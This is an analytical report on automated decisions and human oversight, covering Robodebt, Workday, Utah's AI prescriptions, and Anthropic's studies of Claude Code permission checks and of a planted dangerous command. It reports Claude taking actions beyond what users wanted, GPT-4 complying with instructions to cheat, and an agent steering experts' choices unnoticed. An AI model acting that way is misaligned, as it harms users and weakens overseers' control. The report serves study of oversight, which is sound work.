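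Passing 250 decisions is a fairly weak test for rare harms. A system that makes a mistake 1.2% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 250 in a row right, so a perfect score cannot rule out 12 bad renewals per thousand. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports a study in which Doctronic's treatment plan agreed with a clinician's in 99.2% of cases. However, that study compared diagnoses and treatment plans, and agreement with one clinician doesn't measure harm.

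Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt its AI prescription program. Their chair, Alan Smith, said they had learned of it from the news, and the five-member panel that oversees it contains no doctors. The original list of drugs included blood thinners, which are dangerous for patients with internal bleeding. Officials have since removed several drugs after safety complaints, including one for irregular heartbeat, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told reporters that Doctronic errs towards caution and often passes unclear cases to doctors. This caution limits harm, but it also means the system takes over fewer decisions from doctors.

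### Hiring

Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him between 80 and 100 times. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools scored and ranked applicants and in some cases rejected them automatically, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday denies this. It told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

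On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the case against Workday go ahead, including a claim that its software screens out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in their employment. Channel NewsAsia's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* calls the case a proposed class action, whereas ITPro writes as though the judge had already approved it as one. No court has decided whether the software discriminated.

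Those who say a person decides and those who say the software decides could both be right. If 500 people apply for a job, software might rank them and a recruiter might read only the top 20 applications. She chooses whom to interview, so the employer has made the hiring decision, but the ranking decided the outcome for the other 480, whose applications nobody read.

More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited by Channel NewsAsia. That figure covers everything from drafting job adverts to rejecting candidates, so it is only an upper limit on the share that leave rejections to software. Wrong rejections are even harder to count, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

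### Public benefits

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to decide whether welfare recipients had been overpaid. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the program divided the annual income by 26. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly claim benefits while earning nothing. The program would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight and calculate that she had been overpaid. She would then have to prove that she hadn't been, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

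At its height the system sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Felicity de Somerville, who was caught up in the scheme, told Michael West Media that A$11,500 was taken from her bank account without warning (*‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, 2026).

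A royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In a March 2026 report, the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and cleared the other four, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. One of the two, the senior official Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled another department while preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, as Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports. The NACC made no criminal referrals. People chose and defended the averaging rule, but the program removed the staff who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense.

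Officials were still involved in decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with high scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model had treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that staff received no explanation of the scores. Officials then demanded repayment of whole years of benefits, sometimes over small errors. Harsh application of the law caused much of the harm, and the model helped determine who was affected.

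The authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother across eight years of benefits, and part of that was justified. In November 2026 a court held the state liable to her three children as well, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the partisan site De Dagelijkse Standaard.

The Dutch government fell over the affair in January 2021, and the work of compensating parents is still unfinished. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court found that decisions on parents' actual losses had stalled completely, as Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports. The number of victims is disputed. Seven insiders told NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000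 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The benefits office also stopped its intensive checks in 2020 and began to restart them only in 2025, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026), so taxpayers probably paid for both the compensation and improper benefits that the checks would have caught.

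### Which decisions go first

| Case | Person's part in each decision | Who pays for a wrong one | Main way to discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | None, unless remote staff help | Road users, and Waymo | Crash reports |
| Utah renewals | Doctor reviews all at first, samples later | Patient | Doctors' checks |
| WISeR | Clinician reviews each denial | Patient | Appeal |
| nH Predict | Disputed | Patient | Appeal |
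| Cigna's PxDx | Doctor signs, reportedly in about a second | Patient | Appeal |
| Workday | Disputed | Applicant | Lawsuit |
| Robodebt | Often none | Recipient | Recipient's own records |
| Dutch benefits | Official judges flagged files | Parent | Objection or lawsuit |

All of these decisions are made in large numbers. When a decision recurs millions of times, building software for it is worth the expense, and saving a minute of human attention each time adds up to a lot. But volume cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors also make enormous numbers of diagnoses, and Utah left diagnosis to them.

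How much an error hurts whoever runs the system seems to matter more. Waymo can face lawsuits and recalls and lose its permits after a crash, and it removed the driver only after years of testing. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually keeps the money, and an employer that overlooks a good applicant hires somebody else. Robodebt eventually cost the Australian government a lot of money, but for years each false debt looked like a saving.

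Where appeals are weak, an organisation's errors have few consequences for it and are easier to miss. If it hears from only 12% of the people it refused, it can believe that the other 88% had no case. Measuring outcomes helps only if the measure reflects what matters to the people affected. Crash counts come close to this for passengers and pedestrians. Days of rehabilitation are also easy to count, but meeting a target for them does not mean that the patient can walk.

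This section draws on eight cases, most of which became public because of a lawsuit or an inquiry. Automated decisions that work well attract less attention, so these cases probably make automating decisions look worse than it is.

The cases also differ in whether software may approve or refuse a request by itself. Utah plans to let software renew prescriptions alone but send doubtful cases to a doctor. Medicare requires a clinician for refusals, which leaves approvals easier to automate. Robodebt, by contrast, automated accusations of debt. A mistaken approval can still do harm, particularly with drugs, but it does not leave people fighting for what they were owed.

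## When a person must approve, who really decides?

Medicare requires a clinician to review every denial. Rules like this rest on the assumption that whoever approves a decision also makes it. Psychologists had reasons to doubt that assumption long before software could draft a denial letter.

### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how engineers automate whatever they can in an industrial plant and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, so an operator who takes over after months of watching is out of practice just when the plant is behaving strangely. People also struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Both problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.

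Bainbridge also raised a problem that more attention from the operator would not solve. Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The operator therefore can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect people who are concentrating hard, and expertise doesn't reliably protect them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers, whom one would expect to resist the bias, missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six readers are too few to show how large the effect is.

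Wrong suggestions can also make people more confident. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports five experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi and two colleagues asked 3,132 people hard questions and let them say that they did not know. When the researchers added deliberately wrong AI suggestions, far fewer people admitted ignorance. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiments don't show whether people would do better or worse with an ordinary AI system.

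### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony applies more strongly to AI agents, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's steps arrive faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, the user also understands less of it at each new check.

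They add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system did well, and a tired user's careless approval counts as much as a careful one. Training on such approvals could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less careful.

There is good evidence that people tire of approving things. The evidence that they lose the underlying skill is weaker, because much of it comes from people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, or from developers' own accounts, rather than from tests that follow the same supervisors over many months.

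Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the systems change. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to judge an agent's requests.

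Another view is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and does not help someone with too much to review. I find this their strongest reply, because the insurance handler with 100 seconds per claim would not have gained much from a longer explanation.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will no longer need to oversee AI systems once those systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. They argue that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that training on users' preferences will not produce it if users prefer answers that discourage them from checking.

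### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default for the user's permission before Claude ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole job.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since perfect supervisors would also approve 97% of requests if only the other 3% were harmful. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they caught a mistake. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a choice about the approach than with the latest of a hundred technical requests. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and concerns things the user probably has views about. But approving it gives the user control only if the agent then follows it,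 and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers simply assumed that it would.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous permission request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

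The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the software blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other let through, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the software and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

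Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this, and so could experience, since people who see 50 harmless requests in a row come to expect another. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The seller ran this test itself and published it to explain a change to its product. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. A developer who could destroy a year of her own work would probably look harder, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users notice danger. But developers could catch several times as many of these commands as the testers did and still catch fewer than the software, which caught 89%.

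The 89% should be read alongside the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, in which the software wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

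Some of those 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused permission, so people do sometimes catch these actions, at least when the work is their own. Anthropic itself called the software "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

### Software that approves in the user's place

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a program checks Claude's proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves.

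The change moved people who had kept the old default from being in the loop to being on the loop. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission requests switched off. The new default did not override a setting that people had chosen themselves, so those users gained a check only if they agreed to switch. Among people who had kept the old default, little changed for those who approved requests without reading them, except that a program now checks the requests. Only those who did read the requests lost some control, and they are also the most likely to notice the setting and change it back.

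Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, and a language model graded the harm.

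Auto mode hands over both the checking of actions and the decision about how far the user's instructions extend, because the software has to judge whether the user has already agreed to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier test, the software correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user's instructions covered it. Anthropic also writes the default rules about what to block, although users and their employers can add to them.

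In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on individual and team plans. It noted on the same page that its safety data apply specifically to Claude Code. A deleted file or an unwanted change to a program is relatively easy to define as harmful. It may be harder for software to recognise that an email to a client is tactless or gives away too much, and the coding tests don't measure how well it does this.

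### Who settles the judgement calls?

If software approves the individual actions, people can concentrate on the choices that depend on judgement. They make those choices with an agent that has its own views, and a trial Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how much those views can matter.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a dataset and a coding agent, and asked them to recommend what should happen to a policy programme. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the programme was a fictional advice service for farms. The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. Each choice had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent argued for that answer honestly, without distorting the data, and the analysts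 did not know it had been assigned a preference.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50%. If the coin flip that picked the agent's option had gone the other way, only 14% would have chosen the same option. So the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 choices, assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent. Mediafax reports that 60% of analysts changed their choice when the agent argued against a preference they had already expressed, compared with 6% when it agreed.

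The analysts seemed more independent on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. But the final recommendation depended heavily on the numbers, which depended on the earlier choices about method. In an exploratory analysis, knowing only the agent's assigned preferences was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would therefore step in after most of the choices that determined it had been made.

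TecnoAndroid objects that accepting a sound argument for a reasonable option is not the same as giving up one's judgement. This is fair, because the trial contained no wrong answer for the analysts to catch. The concern arises when many analysts use the same agent. Fifty people working alone would probably make these choices in different ways, and readers could see that the conclusion depended on the choices. If all fifty used an agent with one consistent preference, they might agree only because of that preference.

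Afterwards, 77% of the analysts justified their choices with arguments the agent had given them, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and about half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. In an experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers altered the asking prices on listings. Estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but most of those who admitted it were students. So an organisation can't find out whether its reviewers decide for themselves just by asking them.

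Working with the agent may still have improved the analysis. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. The typical analyst took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But those 11 had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average, so the comparison is weak.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

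Keeping a person involved might be worthwhile even if the AI has most of the influence, provided the two together decide better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

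Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was stronger alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. People who are good at a task can apparently tell when to trust the system, while those who are worse at it than the system overrule it at the wrong moments. Combinations also tended to do worse than the stronger of the two alone on tasks that involved deciding. They showed gains on tasks that involved creating something, although far fewer experiments tested creative tasks.

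Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so they are now better evidence of how people use advice than of how good the advice is. Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a later trial with GPT-4, found a similar pattern among 50 doctors. Those who could use the model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. As models improve, the pattern in the hotel reviews should become more common than the one in the bird photographs.

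These studies measure whether decisions are right, not who makes them. The people judging hotel reviews lowered the accuracy by overruling the AI, so they did have a say. If they had approved every answer, accuracy would have been higher, but they would have had no influence on the decisions. Where a decision has a checkable answer, this loss of accuracy is an argument for letting the better judge decide. That argument is weaker where people are entitled to choose for themselves, or where someone has to answer for the choice.

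### When the approval protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for agencies to adopt systems they should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official who signed off rather than on those who bought or designed the system.

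If an insurer's doctor signs a rejection in about a second, the signature adds almost no scrutiny, but it lets the insurer describe the decision as a doctor's. Removing the doctor would be more honest but would not help the patient.

Green therefore wants an agency to show first that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and that people can carry out the proposed oversight in practice, with evidence open to public review. He does not conclude that software should do the approving. Anthropic starts from much the same finding, that people approve too readily, but draws a different conclusion. They disagree partly because they consider different settings. A developer who uses a coding agent chose it, benefits from it and can stop using it. None of this is true of a benefits claimant subject to an agency's algorithm, so a better automated check would not answer the objection that nobody justified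 the system to the people it affects.

Requiring human approval can still be useful when the reviewer is rushed. It gives the person affected by a decision someone to question, and it limits how many decisions an organisation can make in a day. Both effects shrink as reviews get shorter, which is why the cost of review matters so much to whoever pays for it.

### Supervision by exception

People may also be able to supervise well without approving each step. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks people move from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something needs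 correcting. It concludes that regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action.

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, was less impressed, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, they let 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. Part of the increase may also come from how the product works. Users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, but those who have turned off permission requests have to interrupt it. Anthropic mentions other explanations, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

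Not every interruption is a correction. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Claude often determines when the user gets involved. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This can use people's attention efficiently, but it fails when Claude is confidently wrong and so has no reason to ask. On Anthropic's wider platform, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

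Interruption rates cannot show whether this kind of supervision works, because they don't record what the user missed. Suppose that experienced users interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, a rate of 9%, and that 50 of the 1,000 turns go badly wrong. At that rate, the users could stop 45 of the bad turns in time, or only four or five if they interrupt at random.

A better test would plant mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers, but in the real projects of consenting developers. Researchers could assign some developers to approve each of the agent's actions and others to monitor the agent and interrupt it when needed, then count how many mistakes each group caught before the damage became irreversible. Repeating the test after several months, with some tasks done without the agent, would show whether supervisors lose their skill as Mitchell and colleagues predict. For choices without a right answer,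 researchers could vary the agent's preference at random and see how often the outcome followed it.

Employers could run some of these tests themselves. Besides planting errors, they could watch whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, as suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, who also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge staff. Reviewers who know their employer counts rejections may start rejecting things to look careful.

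## Why do individuals delegate, and what do they want to keep?

People often choose for themselves how much to hand over to an AI system. They do it to save time and effort, because they have come to trust a system after using it, or because they think it will do the job better than they would. Some also find it easier to let a machine do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Employers don't record how often people reject a chatbot's advice about private matters, such as a quarrel at home.

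### The tasks workers would give away

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks.

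When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, their most common reason was that automation would free up time for more valuable work (69% of cases). Other reasons were that the task was repetitive (47%), that automation would improve the quality of the work (47%), and that the task was stressful (26%).

Few tasks averaged near either end of the scale, with about 7% scoring 4 or more and 6% scoring 2 or less. An average of 3 could mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that half the workers wanted to be rid of the task and half wanted to keep it.

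Shao and colleagues also report that workers in 45% of occupations most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. This result is harder to interpret, because the survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who hated a task but doubted that AI could do it alone would also have asked for a partnership.

About 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted that the systems were accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their job, and 16% thought AI lacked human qualities. They answered in the first five months of 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now, and doubts about reliability could fade as systems improve. A wish to keep creative control or a human touch depends less on how well the system performs.

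### Doing the task, leading it and having the last word

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions about life both in and outside work. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, including travel, health, money, communication and emotional support, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area.

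In 41% of the ratings, people wanted AI to do a lot or all of the task, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing. They most wanted to hand over travel and communication. For mental health and emotional support, people wanted no AI at all in 32% of the answers and wanted AI to do everything in 10%.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale of automation obscures several separate choices. They asked people how much of a task the AI should do, how much collaboration the task would need, and how far the AI should lead if it worked with a person. People who wanted AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the task. But how much collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they wanted to hand over, so someone may want an agent to do most of the work and still want to be closely involved.

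The survey had no rating for final authority, so the evidence on it comes from written answers in which people described how they would like the AI to work. One person wanted it to find an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the important decisions.

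However, people explicitly kept a right to review, choose, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable answers. Others may have taken that right for granted, and people who wanted no AI at all never saw the question. Still, this is weak evidence that most people insist on making the final decision. The evidence is clearer that they want help, since people asked the AI to assist or work alongside them in 66% of the answers.

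Trust in the agent was the best predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about 0.47 points more automation, after adjusting for other factors. Each point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with wanting only 0.08 points less. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference, although people were quite concerned about privacy for money and mental health. These are associations between answers to hypothetical questions, and people who badly want to be rid of a chore may persuade themselves to trust the agent.

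The respondents were also more positive about AI than the public, with 62% describing their attitude as positive. In a 2025 Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of US adults were more worried than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say over its use in their own lives.

### Trust before and after a mistake

Psychologists have found that people can be too wary of machines, but can also be more willing to follow a machine than another person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to stake money on the forecasts of either an algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

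In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people estimating numbers or making forecasts gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. People tend to favour the algorithm when they have not seen it fail, when the question has a checkable answer, and when the alternative is a stranger's opinion. They turn against it after they see it make a mistake. Wheeler and colleagues also cite two sets of experiments. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that patients resist medical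 AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them.

People may be less averse to chatbots than to the algorithms in those experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the forecasts and the outcomes, so the errors were obvious. A user who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may never find out what the summary left out, and so may keep trusting the chatbot whether or not it is reliable.

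Experienced AI users seem to delegate more. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. Anthropic reported that the longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly, which fits trust that grows with use better than sudden jumps in the models' ability. But people who like AI are the first to try it, and those it disappoints may stop using it, so neither finding shows that experience made anyone more willing to delegate.

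### Cheating through a machine

People may also delegate to distance themselves from what they do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how this affects honesty with a game in which people see a die roll, report the number and earn one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

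The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The shares who stayed honest were nearly the same in both:

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Program following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
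| Program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they did not have to spell it out, for example when they could turn a dial towards profit instead of writing "report a six when I roll a one". Honesty also fell among people who had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Having something else make the false report apparently made cheating easier even then.

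The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only the setting at the accuracy end, one of seven, counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. But people were not choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, at least a third of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, twice the share expected from random choice among the six dishonest settings. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

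Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". The experiments support this as an effect of delegating, but they show less clearly that people delegate for this reason. The researchers predicted that more people would choose to delegate when the interface let them be vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they had.

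Delegating to a human may also create this distance. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, with no reliable difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a tax game, people asked AI agents to declare slightly less of their income on average (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

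The agents differed much more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. When told to cheat fully at the die game, 42% of the human agents complied, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game the figures were 26% and 61%. Human agents were therefore a check on the person instructing them, and someone who delegates to software may lose that check without noticing. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was adding a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly banned misreporting.

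### Handing over personal judgement

Some people ask a chatbot to settle questions that depend on their own values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for each of these. Claude might confirm a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her, which could distort her beliefs. The user might ask Claude whether her partner is a bad person, and so leave a value judgement to it. Or she might have Claude write her messages to him and send them unchanged,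 which hands over an action. Anthropic published the approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A mild handover of actions might be a user asking "should I send this now?" In a moderate case, the user regularly hands over some significant decisions, and in a severe one, many decisions in different parts of life. Severe cases are rare, but about one conversation in 110 involved at least a moderate handover of actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

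These figures are rough. Claude rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The rates also count conversations, so they do not measure what share of people do this.

Users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts the AI gave them, and they seldom pushed back. The researchers do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since patients also defer to doctors, and a person who asks for a script may be happy with it.

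Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or value judgements against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". However, the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases, so the low ratings partly follow from the definition. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

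Developers train models partly on what users approve of, which could reward disempowering answers. The researchers tested an Anthropic preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people had become more willing to defer to Claude or different people had started leaving ratings.

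### Do people delegate more than they say they want to?

Surveys and usage seem to conflict most over emotional matters. Respondents wanted AI least for emotional support, yet Claude users handed over their judgement most often when they discussed relationships. But both findings describe a minority, though on different scales. In the survey, 10% of answers on mental health and emotional support were for AI doing everything, and about 8% of relationship conversations with Claude had moderate or severe potential for users to hand over their judgement. Claude's logs also leave out people who would never discuss a marriage with a chatbot.

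Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude.ai use in December 2024 and January 2025. They take this as a sign of unmet demand. It could also mean that few people work in those occupations, or that a chat window did not suit their tasks.

The gap between what people say and what they do is clearer for approval. Some people say they want to approve what an agent does, yet Claude Code users approve nearly every request it makes. Habit is a plausible explanation, since testers rejected fewer dangerous commands the longer they had been approving requests. Users who switched permission requests off altogether are better evidence of changed minds, because they had to make a deliberate choice. Experience can also make people less willing to delegate. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, participants tried both delegating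 and reporting for themselves, and 74% then said they would rather do the task themselves in future, though it was a short game with little money at stake.

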